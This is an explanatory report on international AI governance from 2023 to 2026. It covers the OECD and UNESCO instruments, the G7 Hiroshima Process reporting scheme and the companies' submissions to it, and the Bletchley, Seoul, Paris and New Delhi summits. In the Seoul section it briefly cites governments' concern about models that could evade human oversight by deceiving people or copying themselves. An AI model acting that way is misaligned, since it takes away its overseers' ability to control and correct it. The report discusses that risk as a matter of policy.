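# The growth of international AI governance processes, 2023 to 2025

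## What existed before 2023, and what had been added by the end of 2025?

International AI governance is the part of AI policy that governments work out with one another. It consists of shared principles, common methods for testing AI systems, a treaty, and the meetings and bodies where officials negotiate them. Governments agreed their first common standard on AI in May 2019, and at the start of 2023 four general instruments still made up most of international AI governance. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) trace the later surge of initiatives to the release of ChatGPT in 2022 in *Network architecture for global AI policy*. By the end of 2025, a foreign ministry could send officials to a G7 process, a series of summits hosted by different countries, a new UN dialogue and many smaller meetings. Each of these is a venue, or process, meaning a recurring or standing international arrangement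 in which governments deal with AI.

### The instruments of 2019 to 2021

The oldest of the four comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy market economies that compares policies and writes standards. Between September 2018 and February 2019, more than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times to prepare what became the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), better known as the OECD AI Principles. It contains five principles, including transparency, accountability, and respect for human rights and democratic values, and five recommendations to governments on national AI policy and international cooperation. The OECD's 36 members at the time and six other countries adopted it, according to The Japan Times (2019). By May 2024, the OECD (2024)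 counted 47 adherents, including the European Union.

Less than three weeks after the OECD acted, trade and digital ministers of the G20, the forum of the largest economies, met in Tsukuba, Japan, and annexed a set of AI principles to their statement. G20 (2019) describes the principles as "non-binding" and "drawn from the OECD Recommendation on AI". The annex mattered because China and Russia, which belong to the G20 but had not signed the OECD original, had now agreed to the same five headings.

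The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) followed in June 2020. It was the only one of the four that was a body with members rather than a text. Fourteen countries and the EU founded it to turn principles into practical projects, with expert groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. The OECD hosted its secretariat, and Montréal and Paris each had a centre of expertise. The *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) ties the partnership to its founders' "shared democratic values", as set out in the OECD text.

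All three had left out most of the world's governments. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* was the first to include them. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted it on 23 November 2021, by acclamation of 193 member states according to a UNESCO brochure. (The United States had left the agency at the end of 2018 and took no part.) The text is much longer than the OECD's and gives far more space to development, the environment and gender equality. It also says that low- and middle-income countries had been underrepresented in the debate on AI ethics. Member states apply it "on a voluntary basis".

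None of the four was legally binding, and none singled out advanced AI (also called frontier AI), meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. In November 2023, the OECD revised its definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that its principles cover systems that generate text and images.

### What each form can oblige a state to do

An international arrangement may commit a government to a great deal or almost nothing, and its title is a poor guide to which. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* gives the example of two declarations. The 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong is a treaty because the parties meant to create legal rights and duties, while the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment is a statement of aspirations.

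A treaty is the strongest form of international commitment. It requires an intention to be legally bound, parties with the power to make treaties, a written text, and international law as its governing law. It takes effect in stages. Negotiators first adopt the text, which fixes its wording. Each state must then consent to be bound, usually by ratifying the treaty, or by acceding to it if the state joins later. A country can therefore help write a treaty and vote to adopt it, but still have no obligations under its terms years later.

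Like the Rio Declaration, the AI declarations of these years are political texts that states endorse but that do not legally bind them. A government that ignores one may be embarrassed, and perhaps less welcome at the next meeting.

Recommendations of an international organisation carry slightly more weight. The OECD AI Principles are a Recommendation. Unlike an OECD Decision, which binds every member that did not abstain, a Recommendation has no legal force, but the OECD expects adherents to do their best to carry it out, and a committee reports on whether they have.

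The UN General Assembly has 193 members with one vote each. Under the United Nations Charter, it can make recommendations to them, but it cannot order a state to regulate an AI company. It can also create subsidiary bodies and approve the UN budget, whose costs members must share. A state that falls two full years behind on its payments normally loses its vote. The Assembly can therefore set up an AI panel over a member's objections and, if the money comes from the regular budget, charge that member part of the cost. Most resolutions pass without a vote after informal negotiation, as the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly* explains. This means that no state asked for a vote, but not necessarily that every state supports every paragraph.

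The remaining forms are ways of organising work, and what they ask of a state depends on their rules:

- A standing body has continuing members and usually some staff. The duties are those of membership. A country that joins GPAI today must adhere to the OECD Recommendation, show that it promotes responsible AI, be able to nominate qualified experts and pay €20,000 a year, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.
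- A summit series obliges a government to very little beyond turning up. The host draws up the guest list and the agenda, and the series lasts as long as somebody volunteers to host the next one.
- A technical network links agencies, such as the AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks. They can compare methods without any minister having signed a binding text, and a member can also stop cooperating without breaking one.

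### Clubs, universal bodies and the regime complex

Venues differ as much in who may join as in what they can require. A club body chooses its members by invitation, region, wealth or shared values; the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, is the standard example. A universal body, such as the General Assembly, is open to every state. GPAI has grown to 46 countries and the EU but is still a club, because an applicant must accept the OECD's values and then win the consensus of the existing members.

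Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, sorted fifteen AI instruments and institutions by their conditions for entry. Only four were open to all states: UNESCO's Recommendation, the new UN bodies (counted as one case), and two Chinese initiatives, one of them an organisation that did not yet exist. Because they chose prominent cases from each political bloc, the proportion gives a fair idea of how common restricted entry is among the best-known venues, but not across the whole field.

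Political scientists call this sort of arrangement a regime complex, meaning a set of partly overlapping institutions on one subject, none of which has authority over the others. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) defines the term in nearly those words. Japan, for instance, belongs to the G7, the OECD, GPAI and the UN, and no rule determines which body's text on AI prevails if two of them conflict. How far AI governance fits the definition is partly a matter of judgment. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) call the existing regime complex weak, and Geith (2026), in *The AI governance regime complex*, describes nascent arrangements that resemble one.

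### What counts as a new venue

The boundaries of this complex are unclear, so totals vary. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) includes the UN, the G7, the BRICS group of emerging economies, technical standards bodies, the safety institutes and the summits. Geith and colleagues listed more than a hundred institutions, a figure that Guey and colleagues compare with their own fifteen. Global Partners Digital (GPD), a human rights organisation, found more than 50 active initiatives, nearly a quarter of them from within the UN system. GPD's *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape* (2023) includes industry-led schemes. These totals are counts of different things, so they do not conflict.

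The table below uses a narrower rule. It includes a venue if it is international, deals mainly with AI, and either began or received a new mandate between 2023 and 2025. It includes a text only if the text creates or continues a venue. This excludes the African Union's AI strategy and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations' guide to AI governance, which are texts from organisations whose work extends well beyond AI. It also excludes the EU's AI Act, which is the internal law of one union.

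The case of GPAI shows that the tally depends on how the counting rule is worded. In July 2024 its members merged it with the OECD's work on AI and kept the name. The new partnership began with 44 countries (OECD, 2024). The proposal for the merger, *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (OECD, 2024), listed lower costs and less duplication among its reasons. Under the rule just stated, the merger adds one venue because GPAI received a new mandate. A count of newly founded bodies would not change, since GPAI dates from 2020, and a count of separate bodies would fall by one, since two programmes became one.

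Many of the dates below appear in *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a legal note on the Assembly's first AI resolution, and in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Rows in italics are texts and proposals that do not count as venues under the rule but are included because later events make them relevant.

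| Date | Venue or text | Founder | Members | Legal form | Secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Hiroshima AI Process | G7 | Seven states and the EU | Political process with a voluntary code | None of its own; OECD assists |
| Aug 2023 | BRICS AI Study Group | BRICS | Five states at the time | Working group | None |
| Oct 2023 | Commonwealth AI Consortium | Commonwealth | Commonwealth states and partners | Partnership | Commonwealth's |
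| Oct 2023 | Latin American and Caribbean ministerial meetings, from Santiago | Governments of the region | Participating states of the region | Declarations | None of its own |
| *Oct 2023* | *Global AI Governance Initiative* | *China* | *Addressed to all states* | *One government's proposal* | *None* |
| Nov 2023 | AI summit series, from Bletchley | United Kingdom | 28 states and the EU at first; varies by host | Declarations | None; the host organises |
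| Nov 2023 | Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy (opened to endorsement) | United States | 54 states by late 2024 | Declaration, with meetings of endorsing states | None |
| *Mar 2024* | *General Assembly resolution 78/265* | *United States as lead sponsor* | *193 UN members* | *Resolution; creates no body* | *None* |
| May 2024 | Framework Convention on AI | Council of Europe | States that ratify, including some outside Europe | Treaty, with a conference of its parties | Council of Europe's |
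| *July 2024* | *General Assembly resolution 78/311* | *China as lead sponsor* | *193 UN members* | *Resolution; creates no body* | *None* |
| July 2024 | GPAI, in its merged form | OECD and GPAI members | 44 countries at first | Standing body | OECD's |
| *Sept 2024* | *Global Digital Compact* | *General Assembly* | *193 UN members* | *Political text annexed to a resolution* | *None* |
| Oct 2024 | AI and Emerging Tech Working Group | Gulf Cooperation Council | Six Gulf states | Working group | The Council's |
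| Nov 2024 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes (first meeting) | United States as convener | Nine states and the EU | Technical network | None of its own |
| By June 2025 | G20 Task Force on AI | South Africa, as G20 chair | G20 members | Task force | None |
| *July 2025* | *World AI Cooperation Organization* | *China* | *Open to any state, by its stated design* | *Proposal* | *None yet; Shanghai named as seat* |
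| Aug 2025 | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | General Assembly | 40 experts | Standing body under a resolution | UN's |
| Aug 2025 | Global Dialogue on AI Governance | General Assembly | 193 UN members | Recurring meeting under a resolution | UN's |

Thirteen rows meet the rule. The Global Digital Compact is in italics and isn't counted, because it led to the two UN bodies of August 2025, which are already counted. The summits on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM) are a fourteenth venue that meets the rule, but they have no row because they began in The Hague in February 2023 and the table starts in May 2023. The World AI Cooperation Organization was still a proposal in June 2026, when Guey and colleagues published their survey.

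Of the fourteen processes, only the Council of Europe's convention can legally bind a state. None has built a new secretariat, and any staff belong to an older organisation. Only the Global Dialogue gives every UN member a seat by right. It was among the last to be set up, more than two years after the G7's process began.

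## How did the G7's Hiroshima Process become a reporting scheme for AI companies?

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) began as a discussion among the G7 governments and the EU about generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request. At the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, chaired by Japan, the G7 leaders told their ministers to hold the discussion and report within the year. Its subjects included intellectual property, foreign information manipulation and responsible use, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. By the end of November 2026, the most visible product of the process was a public collection of 60 reports in which companies and other organisations describe how they handle AI risks.

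### From a code to a questionnaire

The G7 published two voluntary texts in October 2023. The International Guiding Principles set out in general terms how organisations should develop advanced AI, and the International Code of Conduct turns them into 11 actions. Under the code, developers should identify and reduce risks before and after releasing a system, publish its capabilities and limits, share information about incidents, guard against theft and cyberattack, and give users ways to recognise AI-generated content. Other actions concern research, technical standards and personal data. Much of the code is more specific than the OECD Principles of 2019. The code is guidance for organisations, so a government does not breach it when a company on its territory ignores it.

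In December 2023 the G7's digital ministers combined the two texts in a Comprehensive Policy Framework, which the leaders then endorsed. The framework widened the principles to cover everyone who designs, deploys or uses advanced AI. The G7 had not yet decided how anyone would learn whether companies followed the code.

Italy chaired the G7 in 2024. In the Trento Declaration of 15 March, G7 ministers promised a way to monitor the code of conduct, and the G7 then asked the OECD to design one, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a draft questionnaire with 20 organisations in 10 countries, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The G7 agreed on the final version in December 2024, and the OECD opened it to companies in February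 2025.

Official descriptions of the reporting framework's purpose differ somewhat. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in its *News & Updates*, described the finished framework as a mechanism for checking how far developers comply with the code, while the OECD tells participants that taking part does not certify compliance.

While the OECD worked on the questionnaire, Japan gathered supporters outside the G7. In May 2024 Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the HAIP Friends Group, a voluntary group of governments that support "the spirit" of the process. It began with 49 countries and regions (Digital Watch, *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*) and had 57 countries and one region in October 2025 (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community*, 2025). In March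 2026 it had 66 countries and regions, and a parallel Partners Community had 38 companies and other organisations (the same ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting*, 2026). The Friends Group has met twice in Tokyo and has an action plan for 2026. Most of its members are endorsing texts that other governments negotiated, because the G7 had finished the principles and the code before they joined.

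### How reporting works

An organisation may report if it is based in an OECD country, a GPAI country or another jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD AI Principles. Membership of the Friends Group is not enough. In January 2026 Bogen and colleagues listed 13 Friends whose organisations appeared to be shut out, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. (Three others on the list, Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, may qualify through the EU.)

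The technical conditions for reporting exclude hardly any organisations. The OECD's definition of an advanced AI system for the scheme would cover most AI systems, and organisations that only use AI may also report. A Korean preparatory school has therefore been able to report in both rounds, alongside OpenAI and Google.

The 2025 questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections:

1. identifying and evaluating risks;
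2. managing risks and securing information;
3. publishing information about advanced AI systems;
4. internal governance and the handling of incidents;
5. labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin;
6. research on safety and on risks to society;
7. wider human and global interests, such as digital literacy.

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* matches each section to parts of the code. The first section covers actions 1, 4, 6 and 10. Most answers are free text with no length limit. For instance, respondents explain how they test whether a model is fit to leave development.

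The OECD publishes each submission in full on its website under the submitting organisation's name. The rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* require staff to check that the organisation is based in an eligible place, that every question has an answer, and that the links work. Staff do not assess the substance of the answers. The organisation attests that its answers are accurate, and the OECD may ask it for supporting information, which stays private.

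The only sanction in the rules is removal from the OECD's page of participants, the "HAIP Brand", so a company that never reports faces no penalty. A company that has reported can lose its place if it goes more than a year without a new report, ignores a request for more information, gives inaccurate answers, or acts in a way that contradicts its answers. The OECD does not check the answers, so someone else would probably have to expose a false one first.

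Companies have not kept strictly to the yearly deadline. None of those that reported in April 2025 filed again before June 2026, although the OECD was revising the questionnaire in the meantime. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not published a second report by 30 November 2026. By then, all nine first reports were more than a year old, and the OECD still listed them publicly.

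### Anthropic's submission of April 2025

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first report on 15 April 2025. It is 10 pages long, compared with 30 for OpenAI's and 60 for Microsoft's, according to a table by Bogen and colleagues.

The first question is how the organisation defines and classifies AI risks. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers it in one sentence, which refers the reader to the "Risk Identification" section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. It answers questions on testing, information security and incident response the same way. Of its 39 answers, 32 only refer the reader to other Anthropic pages or documents.

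Anthropic answered "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports to identify risks. It wrote that all staff have security and privacy training when they join and every year afterwards, and that new staff learn about its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to a model's capabilities. It also described the disclaimers and reminders that tell users they are dealing with an AI system.

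The report looks emptier than it is, because the pages it refers to contain a good deal of information. But it does not preserve what Anthropic's policies were in April 2025. Many of the answers lead to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page, which by mid-2026 listed the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the company's outside testers. The American institute took that name only in June 2025. Readers who follow the references therefore find newer text, and nothing in the report shows them what has changed.

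OpenAI answered the same questionnaire on the same day, and at length. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) explains that a model with a "High" capability score needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with a "Critical" score needs them before development can continue. OpenAI wrote that more than 100 outside experts had tried to provoke harmful behaviour from its GPT-4o model before launch. It also named two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo, that had tested another of its models. These answers are far more informative than Anthropic's. The named evaluators could contradict OpenAI if it misdescribed their work, but readers have only the company's word for most of the rest.

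### The update of May 2026

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. The new form distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers (the organisations that put AI systems to use), so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation. The OECD also added questions about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and simplified the form for small firms.

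The OECD (2026) published the names of more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use the reporting scheme. About 20 of them had a report online by the end of November. The rest can still be included in the OECD's next analysis if their reports arrive by 15 January 2027.

The French G7 presidency backed the relaunch, but none of the texts that leaders issued at the summit France hosted in Évian in June mentioned the Hiroshima Process. Reporting continued, and the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026. The process now depends less on G7 leaders' attention than on the OECD's staff and companies' willingness to keep filing, though a mention from the leaders might have helped persuade companies that have not yet taken part.

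### Who reports, and who does not

The OECD's list for 30 November 2026 contains 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Sixteen organisations appear in both years, so the list covers 44 organisations.

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
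| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **25** | **35** |

Organisations in Japan, which founded the process, submitted the most reports in the first round. French organisations submitted none in that round and ten in the second, in the year that France chaired the G7. Without those ten, the second round would have been no larger than the first. This suggests that encouragement from a host government matters a good deal. Italy is a counterexample, because it steered the design of the framework but no Italian organisation has reported. No British organisation has reported either.

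Among the leading developers, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have reported in both years, and the Canadian company Cohere joined them in 2026. Meta and xAI have never reported. The French developer Mistral AI pledged in May 2026 to report, but had published nothing by the end of November. All three had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are also voluntary, at the Seoul summit in 2024. Amazon reported in 2025 and pledged to do so again, but its second report had not appeared by the end of November either. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not eligible, because China does not belong to the OECD or GPAI and does not adhere to the OECD Principles.

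Even organisations that helped design the framework have been slow to use it. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations in the task force that advised the OECD had reported when Bogen and colleagues made their assessment.

### Can anyone check or compare the reports?

Bogen and colleagues read the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. They found that most answers were "high-level and difficult to verify". Few organisations distinguished measures already in force from those they were planning or trying out. Many described safety testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or other results that would let an outsider judge whether the programmes worked. The questionnaire was partly responsible, because a company could answer many of the questions by saying whether it did something, without explaining how.

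The survey is weak evidence because the researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. The criticism of the reports is harder to dismiss because it rests on the documents themselves. It also comes from people sympathetic to the scheme, as Bogen and colleagues regard the framework as a significant advance. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers, Joshua Meltzer, had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the assessment appeared.

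Defenders of the framework make a more limited claim, that it builds trust and spreads good methods without requiring the OECD to act as an auditor. It does this by having participants provide "comparable information on their AI practices", as the OECD (2026) put it at the relaunch. If several suppliers answer the same questions, business customers and officials drafting rules can compare the answers.

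The answers in the first round were also hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about models. Some answered as developers of AI and others as users. It is unclear how much comparison companies want. When researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the participants and proposed scoring or ranking the reports, they met with objections.

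Version 2.0 gives the defenders a better case. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (December 2026) found that 26 of the 31 reporting organisations build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of them reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Only eight described assessments of the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach.

These counts still show only what organisations chose to report, and a ticked box is no easier to verify than a written answer. But omissions may be more informative than claims, because a company has an obvious reason to exaggerate its precautions and little reason to hide them. The 18 organisations that described no assessment of the whole system therefore probably include many that do not carry one out, though some may just have written a short answer.

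Bogen and colleagues recommend making the reports' claims more reliable by having organisations disclose which parts independent auditors have reviewed, when, and with what results. They also suggest that governments in the Friends Group count a good report in a company's favour when they buy AI or award funding. This would give companies more reason to report, but without the audits it would also encourage them to exaggerate.

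## What did the summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris produce?

The United Kingdom began a series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Unlike the Hiroshima Process, the series included China from the start. Governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. The first two summits focused on the risks of advanced AI and produced written promises from the companies that build it. The later two covered many more subjects and attracted many more signatures, but their texts contain hardly any new safety commitments.

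### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government convened the AI Safety Summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI (UK government, *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*, 2023). It kept the meeting small and chose the guests itself. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) lists 27 countries and the EU as guests at the first day's ministerial meeting. Including the host, 28 countries took part, about one in seven UN members. The guests included the rest of the G7, China, India and Saudi Arabia, along with three African countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and two Latin American countries (Brazil and Chile), but not Russia.

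All the countries at the Bletchley summit endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. Much of it repeats the hopes for human-centred and trustworthy AI that governments had been expressing since 2019. The new part concerns frontier AI. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through misuse or because their makers could not control them. They undertook to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop policies to deal with them, but each country could choose its own approach, and the declaration set no limit on what companies could build.

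China's signature mattered because China and the United States had never before endorsed the same text on the dangers of frontier AI. The UK government (2023) named both countries when it announced the "world-first agreement". But the signature committed China to very little. China had published its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks earlier, and was absent from the most practical part of the summit.

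On the second day of the Bletchley summit, a smaller group of leaders met company executives. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries (the G7 members, Australia, South Korea and Singapore) and the EU as participants. The companies included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Together they supported a role for governments in testing new models before and after release.

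Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of four major developers had still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access for pre-release testing that they had promised at Bletchley.

Two other results lasted longer. In its account of the summit for the UK Parliament, the government pointed to the new institute, the first of its kind, and to a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. Before the summit, the government had also encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies, and a stronger version of this idea followed six months later. By the end of the summit, participants knew that South Korea would co-host a largely online meeting within about six months and that France would then host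 a full summit.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* lists its themes as safety, innovation and inclusivity, so the subject had already begun to widen. The format changed less, as the hosts invited largely the same countries as before and again held one meeting for ministers and a smaller one for leaders.

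The leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration. As the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) shows, they were the same eleven participants that had discussed testing on the second day at Bletchley. The declaration treats innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. In an annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, the leaders agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, which was a step towards the network of AI safety institutes.

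Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement the next day. It goes further than the Bletchley text in describing what might go wrong. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) mentions models that could "evade human oversight" by deceiving people or copying themselves. The ministers promised to work with companies on safeguards. They also agreed to develop proposals before the French summit on thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer reduced them.

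China joined the ministers' discussions in Seoul in person but did not sign their statement. The summit therefore produced no government text that both the United States and China endorsed.

Companies made the most specific promises. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, the sixteen signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. Velasco and colleagues regard the commitments as the first agreement among advanced AI companies from so many parts of the world.

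AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, sums up the commitments as three outcomes that companies should achieve. They should manage the risks of their models, be accountable for doing so, and be open about their methods with outsiders, including governments. The main practical duty was to publish a safety framework before the summit in France. The framework had to explain:

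- how the company would assess severe risks before and during training and before release;
- the thresholds at which it would consider such a risk intolerable;
- how it would keep a model's risk below those thresholds;
- what it would do if it could not, up to and including abandoning the model.

Each company set its own thresholds and could withhold details if publishing them would increase the risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. A company could therefore keep its promise to publish with a framework that demanded little of it. Still, the promise was much easier to check than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, because anyone could see on the day of the Paris summit whether a company had published a framework.

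### Did the companies publish?

By 7 February 2025, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had added signatories, bringing the total to 20. In March 2025, the month after the Paris summit, the evaluator METR counted 12 companies with published frontier safety policies. All 12 were signatories, making up 60 per cent of the total, and they included xAI, whose framework was still a draft at the time of the Paris summit.

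Not all 12 policies resulted from the promise. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the Seoul summit. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first days of February 2025, as the deadline arrived. That timing suggests that the date of the Paris summit had some effect on companies that had not acted earlier. The signatories missing from METR's list included Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu.ai.

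The largest developers now have reasons to publish safety frameworks beyond their promise at Seoul. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires big frontier developers to publish one. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, built on commitments from the summits, according to Velasco and colleagues. Because a company may now publish a framework because it has to, the number of frameworks is a poorer measure of the Seoul commitments than it was in early 2025.

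The summits did little to follow up on the commitments, which created no body to read or compare the frameworks. The Paris statement only notes that companies had made voluntary commitments, and the New Delhi declaration does not mention them.

### Paris, February 2025

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and co-chaired it with India on 10 and 11 February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron's government wanted to attract investment to French AI companies and data centres. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the government announced commitments of more than €109 billion. The programme had separate tracks on subjects such as the future of work, innovation and culture, and AI in the public interest.

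The guest list grew along with the programme to include participants from more than 100 countries, as well as companies, researchers and civil society. France also involved some of them in the preparations. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, describes a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. Over seven months, the group mapped AI governance, from technical standards to ethics guidelines, and looked for points of consensus.

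The result was the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. Its six priorities are:

1. wider access to AI;
2. AI that is open, ethical, safe and trustworthy;
3. innovation without excessive market concentration;
4. good effects on work;
5. environmental sustainability;
6. better coordination of international governance.

At the Paris summit, founding members launched a platform to fund and support AI in the public interest. Participants welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency and backed a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs.

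The Paris statement has one short paragraph on safety, in which the signatories praise the work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits and promise to keep addressing the risks to "information integrity", which mainly concerns false and misleading content. The statement does not mention the thresholds for severe risk that ministers had promised to bring to France.

The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published a copy of the Paris statement with 60 signatories: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. CSIS counted 61, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64. The counts probably differ because governments could still join after the summit. China, India, Japan and South Korea signed. Six of the 28 countries at Bletchley are missing from the Canadian copy: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States.

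The two best-known non-signatories had different reasons. A British government spokesperson said that the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. The UK did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

The United States gave no formal explanation of its refusal, but Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris leaves little doubt about its attitude. Vance warned that "excessive regulation" would deter innovation and risk-taking, as DW (2025) reported, and said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. One set of amendments probably could not have satisfied both governments, because more detail on security might have pleased London, but Washington objected to the general direction of the discussion.

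EU member states had approved the EU's endorsement of the statement by 6 February, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Neither refusal, then, can have been a reaction to a last-minute text. Diplomats had largely finished the statement before the leaders arrived, and the summit served to announce it.

Paris also put less in writing about the next meeting than Bletchley had. The statement names four upcoming events, including a summit in Kigali and China's World AI Conference, but not the next summit in the series. The series continued because India offered to host one.

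### New Delhi, February 2026

India called its summit the AI Impact Summit and organised it around seven subjects, or "chakras", including skills, access to AI for poorer people, energy efficiency, science and economic growth. The summit's declaration is almost entirely about spreading AI's benefits, especially by helping more countries obtain computing power and use AI in their own economies.

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list includes the United States, the United Kingdom and China, as well as Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine. Twelve of the endorsers are African countries, compared with three at Bletchley and seven in Paris. Nigeria and South Africa, two of the continent's largest economies, signed in Paris but are not on this list.

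Published totals of the New Delhi declaration's endorsers differ because governments kept joining. India's electronics ministry counted 88 on 21 February. Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the number to 91. The Indian embassy in Belgrade's copy, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi (February 18* (2026), lists 89, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. The foreign ministry's list adds Colombia.

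| Text | Countries that endorsed it | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, Nov 2023 | 28 (and the EU) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 (and the EU) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 (and the EU) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris statement, Feb 2025 | 58 (and two regional bodies) | No | No | Yes |
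| New Delhi Declaration, Feb 2026 | 90 (and two organisations) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

India thus won the support of the two governments that had declined to sign in Paris, and kept China's. The declaration's wording helps to explain how, since a government could endorse it without changing any policy. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and stresses national sovereignty. It mostly "takes note" of the summit's products, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging something without approving it. These products include a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses that other countries could copy, and a network of scientific institutions.

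The section on "secure and trusted AI" supports "industry-led voluntary measures" and discusses creating a shared library of testing tools. The declaration does not use the word "safety" or mention frontier AI or the three earlier summits, the first of which focused on catastrophic risk.

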